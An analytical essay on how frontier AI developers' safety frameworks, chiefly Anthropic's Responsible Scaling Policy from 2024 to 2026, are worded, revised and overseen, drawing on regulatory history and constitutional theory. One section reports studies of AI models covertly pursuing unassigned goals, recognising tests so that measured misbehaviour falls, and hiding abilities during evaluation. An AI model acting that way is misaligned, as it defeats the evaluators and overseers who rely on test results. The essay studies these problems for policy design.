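The February version removed the lower of the two March 2025 thresholds, which concerned entry-level researchers. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was struggling to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed that threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic also dropped a duty to set out, once a model crossed the threshold, an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

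The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic removed the threshold to avoid the duty. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every later model that was clearly more capable, so it would not have to rely on the threshold alone. Williams and Freund also think the new Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis. But the old duty applied at a lower capability level than any remaining research threshold.

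Readers noticed that the seemingly precise February wording could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic chose the first meaning, explaining in a footnote that if AI normally improves ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means improving about 81-fold, which is two years' progress in one.

The two readings can set very different thresholds. If the pace of progress rises with the square root of researchers' productivity, a model that doubles their productivity speeds up progress by only 41 per cent. Doubling the pace would take a fourfold rise in productivity. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance, but for anyone who had relied on the productivity reading, it would have raised the threshold considerably.

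The July version raised the threshold again. Suppose Anthropic expects AI to improve by 10 points a year on some index without AI's help, and the fastest sustained pace in the past was 15. Under the April wording, 20 points a year would cross the threshold. Under the July wording, it would take 30. The April version also required only that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, while the July version required that this seem likely. The added comparison with the fastest past pace probably prevents an ordinary burst of progress from crossing the threshold by mistake, but it also lets Anthropic's models speed up research more before they reach it.

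A weakness of all these versions is that Anthropic decides whether its own models have crossed the threshold. The last two also depend on how fast AI would have improved without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Estimates of that speed will get worse as models do more of the research, because the last period without their help will be further in the past.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, removed a number. Its February 2025 framework described a model that substantially accelerates AI progress and gave "2x" as an example. A later version kept substantial acceleration but dropped the figure. The company may have seen little point in a number it couldn't measure, but the figure was still useful. If models had tripled the pace of progress, Google DeepMind could hardly have denied that this was substantial without contradicting its own example. Without the example, outsiders can't tell whether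 a 50 per cent or even a threefold acceleration counts.

### What a "strong argument" has to show

The most open-ended test is in Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. At each threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards this will take. It admits that developers may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is, and thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

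A test this open can still be demanding if the developer has to prove safety. Anthropic has described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

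Suppose a strong argument requires 95 per cent confidence, and the evidence leaves a 30 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. If the developer must show that the model is safe, it fails and has to strengthen its safeguards. If somebody else must show that the model is dangerous, they fail too, and the developer can go ahead. The two tests give opposite results for every model whose chance of being dangerous is between 5 and 95 per cent. When evidence is this poor, who bears the burden of proof matters more than how precisely the threshold is described.

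The developer can also fail to notice that its own argument is weak. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence once models can automate research, because by then AI systems may have written much of the safety analysis and could have manipulated it. Anthropic doesn't say how a reader would tell whether an argument meets those standards. Whether to require particular safeguards or only a result is a separate choice, but a vague result leaves the same room for judgement.

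### Loosening by interpretation

Precise wording does little to strengthen a commitment that the developer can easily amend. A developer that wants to escape the commitment will amend the text, reinterpret it or openly break it, whichever costs least. The table shows the highest cost, in millions of dollars, that the developer would bear to keep the commitment, again assuming that an open breach costs $200 million.

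| Wording | Amendment costs 10 | Amendment costs 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Vague (reinterpretation costs 40) | 10 | 40 |
| Precise (reinterpretation costs 150) | 10 | 150 |

A vague standard that is hard to amend binds this developer four times as strongly as a precise rule that is easy to amend.

Precise wording may, however, make a commitment harder to amend. A developer that wants to loosen a number has to change it in public, and critics can quote the old figure next to the new one. If the publicity raised the cost of amendment from 10 to 60, the precise rule would hold better than the vague but rigid standard. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) finds that most changes to safety frameworks weaken or remove a commitment. Zhu compared the full texts of Anthropic's February and April versions and counted five material changes among 61 commitments. The marked-up copy that Anthropic published showed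 all five.

When a developer changes how it interprets a general standard, comparing versions of the text won't reveal the change. Suppose a developer first interprets "significantly help" as raising a novice's chance of building a weapon by 10 percentage points, then raises that figure by a fifth with each new model. After four models, the threshold is almost 21 points, though the text hasn't changed. No single increase looks like a weakening of the commitment, and the staff who made the latest one may not know what the original interpretation was.

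A standard can also drift because the point of comparison moves. If each model raises an attacker's chance of success by 8 percentage points over the previous model, the developer can say each time that the new model adds little. After five models, the attacker has gained 40 points. Anthropic partly guards against this in its current threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons by comparing its models with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

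Developers have most reason to interpret a threshold in their own favor when crossing it is expensive. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic cited this incentive as one justification for rewriting its policy in 2026. Reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Anthropic says that in unclear cases it assumed the threshold had been crossed and applied the safeguards, but this was at a lower threshold, where it considered the cost reasonable. Those cases are therefore weak evidence of how it would interpret a vague threshold that could stop a launch.

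Readers can also disagree about whether a text contained a condition at all. Williams and Freund note that the October 2024 escape clause, in a footnote, made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle on what rivals did. Many readers still took the pause pledge as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post explaining the 2026 rewrite, one commenter objected that the policy had been written as unconditional. He argued that Anthropic could have said directly that its promise depended on other companies, if that was what it meant.

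### Standards first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for starting with standards. It proposed that governments first require AI developers to follow broad safety principles, then move towards specific rules as regulators learn more. In the cost example, this means paying for a rule only once people expect it to last 16 months.

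The history of Anthropic's thresholds fits this reasoning. In October 2024, its weapons threshold covered models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. The threshold still used that phrase in July 2026, although Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from it and added a condition about catastrophic damage. Anthropic's more exact research threshold changed four times in that period. But a vague phrase lasts longer partly because its author can change what it means, so keeping the phrase doesn't show that the protection stayed the same.

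Anthropic says it hopes its recommendations will become "increasingly specific over time", and one already has. In April 2026, its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons referred to models that could significantly help, for example, moderately resourced teams with expert support. By July, it referred to a model that could replace a specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates. The July version also lowered the scale of harm from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse. That change made the threshold stricter as well as clearer, so adding detail does not always loosen a commitment.

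Schuett and colleagues made it a condition that regulators closely monitor how developers apply the principles and urgently build the expertise to do so. Voluntary frameworks don't meet this condition. A developer that writes its own standard also decides what it means and whether its model has crossed it, rather than leaving those decisions to a court or regulator. Williams and Freund accept most of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite, but object that the company will in effect be "grading its own homework".

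A developer could reduce this problem without waiting for a regulator. Each time it applied a vague threshold, it could publish how it had interpreted the wording, which evidence had been decisive, and what result would have led to the opposite decision. It could then promise to keep that interpretation for later models unless it went through the full amendment procedure, so that stretching the meaning of a threshold would be as hard as changing its wording. Courts turn broad standards into narrower rules in much the same way, one case at a time. The developer would need to work out precise rules only for questions that had actually come up.

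## Prescribing safeguards, results or management

A developer has to act when its model reaches a capability threshold, and the rest of the commitment specifies how. The developer may promise a particular safeguard, such as a filter that blocks questions about making pathogens. It may promise a result, for instance that testers will fail to get dangerous answers from the model. Or it may promise to manage the risk by searching for dangers, planning how to deal with them and checking that the plans work.

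Governments have regulated factories and food by prescribing safeguards, results or management. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) ties each approach to a stage of a firm's work. Technology rules govern what the firm does, performance rules govern the results, and management rules govern how the firm plans. A meat plant might have to install a certain refrigerator, keep Salmonella below a certain level, or write a plan that identifies every point where the meat could become contaminated.

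### Which type suits AI

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice depends on how easily a regulator can measure the harm and how much firms differ from one another and change over time. If the harm is easy to measure, the regulator can set a result and let firms find the cheapest way to reach it. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, the regulator can prescribe a technology. Management rules make most sense when neither condition holds.

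AI fits that description, mainly because it changes so fast. A safeguard that suits this year's models may not suit next year's. Catastrophes are also too rare for anyone to measure directly how well a developer prevents them. Differences among developers matter less, since only about a dozen publish safety frameworks, and they build similar models with similar methods. By comparison, one American rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 sites.

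*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) summarises a workshop of regulators and researchers on rules that set results. Such rules generally cope better with new technology and new hazards than rules that prescribe a design. For rare disasters, however, regulators have to predict performance, and one participant warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms interpret their own data so that their approach looks safe. Another point raised at the workshop was that a prescribed design may be better when the risk is high and a known technology works well. Coglianese and colleagues searched for systematic studies comparing the two approaches and found none, so the case for either rests largely on reasoning and examples.

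A commitment can stay in place long after it stops giving much protection. A commitment to use a specific safeguard goes out of date once attackers learn to get round that safeguard or someone invents a better one. A commitment to achieve a result still applies in both cases, because the developer can change its methods without changing the commitment. A commitment to manage risk can still apply after almost any change, including a change in which risks matter, but it guarantees the least of the three.

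### Houses that leaked under a sound rule

New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code, which came into force on 1 January 1993. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the government wanted more innovation and efficiency. The code required walls to keep out damaging water but let builders choose how.

Over the next decade, many builders put smooth, plaster-like cladding directly over untreated timber frames, often on houses with little or no roof overhang. When the cladding cracked, water got in and could not drain away, so the frames rotted out of sight. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the resulting liability and says the episode is widely seen as a model of how not to do this kind of regulation.

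Officials approving a house had to predict whether its walls would leak years later. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* points to weak feedback in a system where each local authority applied the code itself. A council could therefore keep approving a design that was already failing in another town. The paper also finds that insurance and lawsuits did little to identify or price the main causes of leaks.

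The requirement that walls keep out water never went out of date, but the way of checking whether a wall met it failed. People who assess an AI model before release face a similar problem, because they have to predict how it will behave with millions of users. A commitment to a result therefore needs checks after release, and developers need to tell one another about safeguards that fail. They would learn of a new way to trick a model much sooner than a homeowner discovers rot, but they might not learn that a safeguard against biological attacks had failed until an attack happened.

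A commitment to good management instead of a result might not have saved the houses. In *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, May (2007) examined building and fire safety, food safety and nuclear power, and found gaps in accountability both where regulators targeted results and where they targeted firms' management systems.

### Engines that recognised the test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests. The official test ran a car on rollers in a laboratory, following a set pattern of speeds. The software detected the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

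Emissions should suit a performance rule well, because exhaust is far easier to measure than the future dampness of a wall. But the rule failed because software could detect differences between the test and ordinary driving. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed these differences by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment, and the European Union later added road tests to its approval procedure.

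An AI model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers set out to cheat. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied AI systems that covertly pursue goals nobody gave them. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that special training reduced the rate of this behaviour in models like OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini from around 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning showed that they often recognised the tests, and the researchers found that this awareness itself lowered the rate. Part of the improvement may therefore depend on the models recognising that they are being tested.

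A rough calculation shows how much a model's awareness of being tested could distort the results. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in the rest at the same rate *r* as in real use. The measured rate is then (1 − *a*)*r*. If the measured rate is 0.4 per cent and the model recognises half of its tests, the true rate is 0.8 per cent. If it recognises nine in ten, the true rate is 4 per cent. For awareness to explain the whole fall from 13 per cent, the model would have to recognise about 97 per cent of its tests, assuming it recognised none before the training. So the training may well have helped a great deal. But a developer that had promised a rate below 1 per cent would be in breach if the model recognised more than 60 per cent of its tests, and the test results would not reveal the breach.

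How testers define misbehaviour can matter just as much. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a stricter definition of deception cut the measured rate in one coding task from 57 per cent to 2.1 per cent. The model would have met a 5 per cent limit only under the stricter definition.

Apollo Research also distinguishes between a model's awareness of which behaviour earns a good score and its more specific awareness that somebody is testing its honesty or ethics. Making a test of honesty look like ordinary work deals with the second kind of awareness, but a model can still behave well for the sake of the score.

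The problem has probably grown since then, because Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. The remedy for cars was to measure them on the road. An AI developer can likewise compare a model's behaviour in tests and in real use, which should expose some kinds of deception. But the developer can't wait for real use to show whether the model will help somebody make a weapon. A model that hides an ability during tests is even harder to catch, because it may show no sign of the ability until someone needs it.

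### What developers promise now

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. It groups safeguards by purpose: protecting a model from theft, preventing misuse, and providing evidence that the model is safe when the other measures are not enough. Commitments for each purpose can prescribe a safeguard, a result or a way of managing risk.

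| Commitment | Type | What happens as technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| Run classifiers on users' requests and the model's answers | Named safeguard | New attacks get past them, but the developer still complies |
| Protect the model's weights against a stated kind of attacker | Result | The protection must improve as such attackers do |
| Write a safety argument before release and have it reviewed | Management | The duty stays the same, but each argument may soon be wrong |

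Classifiers are separate programs that check whether a request or an answer is dangerous. They work whether or not the main model treats a conversation as a test, which is an advantage of requiring a specific safeguard that the building and emissions cases don't show.

Security levels defined by the type of attacker they must withstand stay relevant as threats change. If a developer promises to withstand organised criminals, and criminals start using AI to find software flaws, the developer must improve its defences without anyone amending the text. But keeping the promise can become far more expensive than the developer expected, or impossible. And since a successful thief may leave no trace, the developer again has to predict whether its defences would hold.

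A written safety argument, often called a safety case, is a management requirement if the developer only has to write and review it. It becomes a commitment to a result if the developer may release the model only when the argument shows that the risk is below a set limit. Stelling and colleagues describe three usual arguments: the model lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The first can fail when a more capable model replaces the current one, and the second can fail when someone finds a new attack. The third is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

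Many commitments don't yet fit any of the types well, because developers often promise to develop a safeguard later instead of naming it or stating what it must achieve. Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. This is a serious gap in a commitment to management, whose main advantage is that it can respond to dangers nobody has listed. However, the scores measure what the documents contain, and developers may do more than they have written down.

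### One safeguard in three versions

Suppose a developer wants to prevent people from using its model to make biological weapons. It could write any of these commitments.

| Type | Wording |
|---|---|
| Named safeguard | We will run classifiers on every request and answer, and block any that would help someone make a biological weapon. |
| Result | Outside testers seeking help with biological weapons will succeed in no more than 5 per cent of their attempts. |
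| Management | We will keep a list of known attacks, test our safeguards against each one every month, assess new attacks within a week and record our decisions. An outside auditor will check the records. |

Somebody then discovers that users can get past the classifiers by splitting a dangerous question into dozens of harmless-looking ones and sending them from separate accounts. This attack works 60 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for older attacks.

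Under the first version, the developer keeps its promise by leaving the classifiers on. Monitoring that linked the accounts might stop the attack, but the commitment doesn't require it. The classifiers still stop people who haven't heard of the new method, and the developer can't quietly switch them off to save money. But if a better safeguard made them unnecessary, the developer would have to keep paying for them until it amended the commitment.

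Whether the developer breaks the second version depends on how often the testers use the new attack. If they use it in a tenth of their attempts, 7.8 per cent of all attempts succeed and the model fails. If they use it in only one attempt in 25, 4.3 per cent succeed and the model passes. A real attacker who knew the method would use nothing else, so the limit should apply to the most successful attack, not to the average of all attempts. The developer would then have to repair its safeguards or withdraw the model, and it could add monitoring without changing the commitment. But if the testers return only every six months, the weakness could last almost that long before anyone has to act on it.

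The third version makes the developer act soonest, provided it hears of the attack. Staff have to assess the attack and record a decision within a week. They might link the accounts, or decide that the attack is too laborious to worry about. Staff would keep the promise either way, and an auditor who checks only the records would accept either decision.

The developer could combine the three by committing to search for new attacks every month, to keep any attack from succeeding more than 5 per cent of the time, and to keep the classifiers unless it could show that another safeguard worked at least as well. Regulators already use such exceptions, which Coglianese and colleagues call equivalency clauses, to let firms depart from a prescribed design. The clause maintains a minimum level of protection without requiring the developer to keep an obsolete safeguard, but somebody other than the developer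 should judge whether the replacement is as good.

### A process that may change nothing

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue for basing AI regulation mainly on management. They say that fixed rules, which they compare to guardrails on a road, require regulators to know in advance where the technology will go. For example, a rule against using race as a variable may not prevent discrimination if the model can infer race from postcodes. Uniform performance tests suit narrow tools such as AI-assisted brakes, but not models that people use for almost anything.

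Coglianese and Crum would instead require companies to identify possible harms, adopt procedures to reduce them, monitor the results and keep revising their plans. Regulators could set stricter requirements for riskier systems and, at the strictest, approve the plans themselves. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review might have led to more night-time testing of the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. They also accept a few specific rules alongside the plans, such as requiring chatbots to refer people to a crisis line when they ask how to harm themselves.

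Their argument from the variety of AI's uses is weaker for safety frameworks, which cover a short list of severe harms. A developer can define help with a biological weapon much more easily than it can list every way a chatbot might do damage. Their argument from the speed of change applies fully to these frameworks.

A company can also follow a process without lowering the risk. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that firms may merely "go through the motions" and that auditors will have to check them. For example, in 2000 and 2001, American officials closely reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants that had to plan for contamination. They found significant violations in 44, of which 42 had not fully analysed their hazards. Yet Coglianese and Lazer also report that Salmonella fell by about 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product, after the planning requirement took effect. Even flawed plans may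 have helped, but the government had also set limits on Salmonella, which may explain part of the fall.

The inspectors could see whether a plant followed its plan but often lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans. At that pace, an AI developer's plan would be obsolete long before anyone reviewed it. But there are so few leading developers that a regulator could examine each plan closely if it hired people with the right skills.

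Penalties may encourage developers to promise little more than a process. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A prosecutor could easily prove that a developer had switched off its classifiers, but would struggle to prove that it had thought too little about a risk.

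A duty to act on the findings can even discourage a company from looking. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm has a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. It expects to gain $100,000, so it plans as long as planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a problem the regulator would require it to fix for $2 million, the firm expects to lose $100,000 even before paying for the planning, so it prefers not to plan. An AI developer that has promised to fix every danger it finds has the same reason to search half-heartedly. The promise therefore needs to include a duty to search, and the auditor has to be able to run its own tests.

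## Fixing the decision procedure and leaving the threshold open

A developer can commit to a procedure for judging a model, such as searching for dangers and letting an auditor run tests, without committing to a conclusion. It could make only that procedure hard to change in its safety framework and revise the capability thresholds as the evidence changes.

Procedures go out of date more slowly than thresholds. A description of a dangerous ability may be wrong within a year, but a duty to report on risk every six months is useful whatever the report has to cover. If the best term for a threshold is six months, as in the earlier example of expiring commitments, the same formula gives 18 months for a procedure that takes as much work to renew but goes out of date one-ninth as fast.

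The table lists the parts of the procedure that a developer could fix.

| Part of the procedure | What the developer could fix | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The board must approve the release of the most capable models | Which models it approves |
| On what evidence | Staff who did not build the model test it without its safeguards | Which tests they run |
| How often | A public report on risk at least every six months | What the report concludes |
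| Outside review | Reviewers with no stake in the company comment before release | Whether the company agrees |
| Publishing changes | The company lists every change, with reasons, a month ahead | What it changes |

Williams and Freund suggest board approval of this kind as a fairly easy way to make Anthropic more accountable. A committee of ten might need eight votes to change anything in the middle column and only six to change a threshold.

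### Ely's referee and Tribe's reply

American constitutional lawyers have argued about a similar division. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), John Hart Ely held that the US Constitution is mostly about how government makes decisions, and leaves the choice of policies to voters and their representatives. He thought judges should step in mainly when that process breaks down, either because people in power block the channels through which others could replace them or because a majority systematically disadvantages a minority out of prejudice. Ely compared the judge to a referee, who intervenes when one team gains an unfair advantage but not because the wrong team has scored.

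Ely also thought that attempts to freeze particular policies in the Constitution had a poor record. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and had to pass another amendment in 1933 to undo it. A rigid capability threshold carries the same risk, and it may look mistaken after little more than a year.

Laurence Tribe replied in an article of the same year, *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories*. He pointed out that the Constitution also makes openly substantive promises, such as religious freedom and the abolition of slavery, and argued that nobody can choose or police a procedure without substantive views. For example, a law against pickpockets and a law against Catholics each burden a group, and a judge who says that only the second shows a failure of the process must already have a view about which conduct deserves protection.

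A developer's procedure contains hidden choices of the same kind. Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. A different procedure could require it to show that the risk is below a fixed limit. Suppose a model brings benefits of 60 units and expected harm of 50, and the limit on harm is 20. The model would pass the first test but fail the second, so the choice of test largely determines the result.

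Tribe's argument means that a developer can't present a fixed procedure as neutral, though the procedure can still have value. Ely's theory is also hard to apply to a company. He could leave policy to the political process because voters can remove the people who make it, but the people an AI model might harm have no such power over a developer's board. By Ely's own test, a referee should distrust a process that gives them no voice.

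The abolition of slavery also suggests that a substantive rule can safely be rigid when nobody should ever want an exception to it. The ban on alcohol was different, because Americans had reason to revisit it. A developer could look for a few commitments it would never have a good reason to abandon, even if it might have good reason to revise most of its thresholds.

### Review dates set in advance

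If thresholds are to move with the evidence, someone has to make sure that the evidence is gathered and reviewed. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen studied this problem in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010), a survey of American rules on health, safety and the environment. A regulator practises planned adaptation if it commits in advance to reopening a rule and organises research to inform the review. The three researchers found few programmes that did both.

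Limits on fine particles in the air are one example. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits every five years with advice from an independent scientific committee. The agency can change the limits, but they must protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the agency may not weigh the cost of compliance when it sets them. The law therefore fixes a substantive commitment as well as a procedure, while leaving the threshold open.

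The agency has not kept to its dates. It completed reviews of the particle limits in 1987, 1997, 2006 and 2012, each more than five years after the previous one. The 1997 review came only after the American Lung Association sued and a court set a deadline. The public has no comparable right to sue over a late Risk Report.

Five years would be useless for AI, and even a short interval leaves gaps. If an important change is equally likely to happen at any time, it waits on average half the interval for the next review, which is six months if reviews are yearly. The developer can add an early review whenever something important happens, but this helps only if somebody notices. Let *T* be the interval and *n* the chance that staff notice the change at once. The average wait is then

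(1 − *n*)*T*/2.

If reviews are yearly and *n* is one half, the wait is three months, the same as with reviews every six months and no early ones. OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, so a developer should not assume that *n* is high.

Developers also tend to neglect the research that planned adaptation requires. A review achieves little if the studies that could settle the question finish six months later. A developer that sets a review date should commission the studies at the same time and choose ones short enough to finish before the review.

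### Anthropic's procedure between February and July

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) largely fixed the procedure and left the substance open. The company stopped listing specific safeguards for future models, an approach it had come to consider "overly rigid", and instead promised to report, explain and accept some outside review. By July, it had also changed several of those promises.

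| Procedural term | Version 3.0 (24 February 2026) | Version 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Reports | Every three to six months | The same |
| Criticism inside the company | Separate internal reviewers comment on the draft | Anthropic asks for internal feedback |
| Staff who see the full report | All with regular clearance | At least 200 |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Anthropic consults the board and the Trust | The Trust must approve |
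| When outside review is compulsory | The model is "highly capable" and the public report is significantly redacted | The same, and whenever the Trust asks |
| Gaps in the public report | No duty to disclose each redaction | Anthropic discloses each one |

Some of the changes strengthened oversight and others weakened it. In April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained powers over outside review and a right to regular briefings. Those powers matter because the trustees hold no shares. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, had become a trustee. Scrutiny inside the company became weaker on paper. Anthropic's explanation that some information is too sensitive to share with every employee of a growing company is plausible, but fewer employees can now tell whether a redaction hides something important.

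Version 3.4 also covers fewer internal models. In February, Anthropic had to include any internal model that posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. By July, the risk had to come from misalignment or automated research and be significantly greater than what an earlier report had covered. An internal model that was unusually dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would have had to be included in February but not in July.

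A less obvious weakness of the compulsory outside review is that it depends on the threshold. A model is "highly capable", and therefore subject to the review, only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. The company has changed that threshold twice since February, and each change also altered when it must accept a review. Anthropic can therefore loosen a fixed procedure without amending it. The Trust's power to ask for a review at any time is the better design, because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

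Outside reviewers also enter the process late. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, then send it to the board and the Trust. The reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to schedule their review before the board's.

The separate yearly review of procedural compliance expressly excludes substantive outcomes, so the company could still pass if it published every report on time but each one reached a reckless conclusion.

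Anthropic's board can repeal every term in the table after consulting the Trust, including the Trust's own power to approve reviewers. Only the trustees' power to elect directors would remain, because it isn't part of the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concluded that the whole arrangement depends on trust, since the company can change the policy's contents at any time.

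### What reviewers have been able to say

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report give an early idea of what outside review can do. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

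The terms then improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-level access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware and office space. They could publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

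Three weeks later METR published two more documents. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

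So the public learned that a well-informed outsider doubted Anthropic's reading of a threshold, but could not see most of the reasons. The review was still valuable, because without it the public would have had only the company's opinion. But it was slow, appearing 113 days after the date of the models it assessed. If task length doubles every 89 days, it grows 2.4-fold in that time. Anthropic's policy also attaches no consequence to a reviewer's disagreement.

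### What the law requires when a framework changes

A developer can't repeal a duty imposed by legislation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If a developer materially modifies its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further, requiring developers that sign it to assess their framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it has become inadequate or that they are not following it. A serious incident can be such a ground. The assessment covers whether the framework is good enough and whether the developer has kept to it. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the text changed.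 The developer must give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that leaves it must still show some other way of meeting its duties under the EU AI Act.

Neither text stops a developer from weakening a commitment, and neither requires notice beforehand. California's 30-day deadline would have been too long to help with a release as quick as Astra's, because a developer could loosen its framework, release a model and justify the change four weeks later. Anthropic's rule is stricter than California's because it requires publication by the day a change takes effect. Zhu adds that neither jurisdiction requires developers to identify each change, so readers given a general justification may have to find the details themselves.

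A developer may also be able to choose which of its documents the law protects. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations. If the duty to justify changes applies only to that document, the company can put its more ambitious promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy and revise them under its own rules. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that the critic Nathan Calvin calls the compliance framework weaker and says it has no binding provisions on the company's internal use of models. Amodei defends both documents as necessary for flexibility.

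Zhu found that Anthropic's compliance framework had four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and that the company had withdrawn the first three from its portal. Readers can see what the company says it changed but can't check this against the earlier versions. The company has done better with its safety goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows the original wording and target date of each goal that Anthropic has completed or substantially altered.

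### A developer that follows every step

Suppose a developer tests a new model properly and publishes its risk report on time. In the report, the developer estimates a 5 per cent chance that the model will contribute to a catastrophe within a year. Staff comment on the draft, outside reviewers agree with the estimate, and an auditor confirms that the company has followed every procedure. The chief executive then decides that the benefits are worth the risk and releases the model.

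Anthropic's current policy would allow this in many circumstances. A report that relied mainly on the dangers of rivals' models would need approval from the board and the Trust. If the company had a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would have to delay until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained. But if it had no such lead and argued only that the benefits outweighed the risk, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could go ahead and inform the board and the Trust afterwards.

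The procedure would still have some effect, since customers could avoid the model, employees could resign, and legislators would have an official admission to act on. The developer would also find it hard to claim later that nobody had known. But Williams and Freund expect such a report to provoke much less reaction than a broken pledge to pause.

Some invented figures show what a substantive limit would add. Releasing the model is worth $300 million to the developer. Honestly reporting a high risk costs it $80 million in lost customers and staff, while understating the risk costs $120 million on average, because somebody may expose the understatement. If the developer also commits not to release any model whose risk is above a stated limit, breaking that commitment costs it $350 million. The table gives the developer's net gain in millions of dollars.

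| Arrangement | Report honestly and release | Understate the risk and release | Hold the model back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure only | 220 | 180 | 0 |
| Limit, with the developer judging the risk | −130 | 180 | 0 |
| Limit, with outsiders judging the risk | −130 | −170 | 0 |

If the developer commits only to a procedure, it tells the truth and releases the model. If it also commits to a limit but judges the risk itself, it still releases the model but no longer tells the truth, which is worse than having no limit. Anthropic cited a similar incentive when it rewrote its policy. The limit changes the outcome only if someone else decides whether the model exceeds it.

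Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a limit of this kind. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels", but it judged the risks itself. The EU Code has the same weakness. Its signatories may go ahead only if they determine that the risks are acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves.

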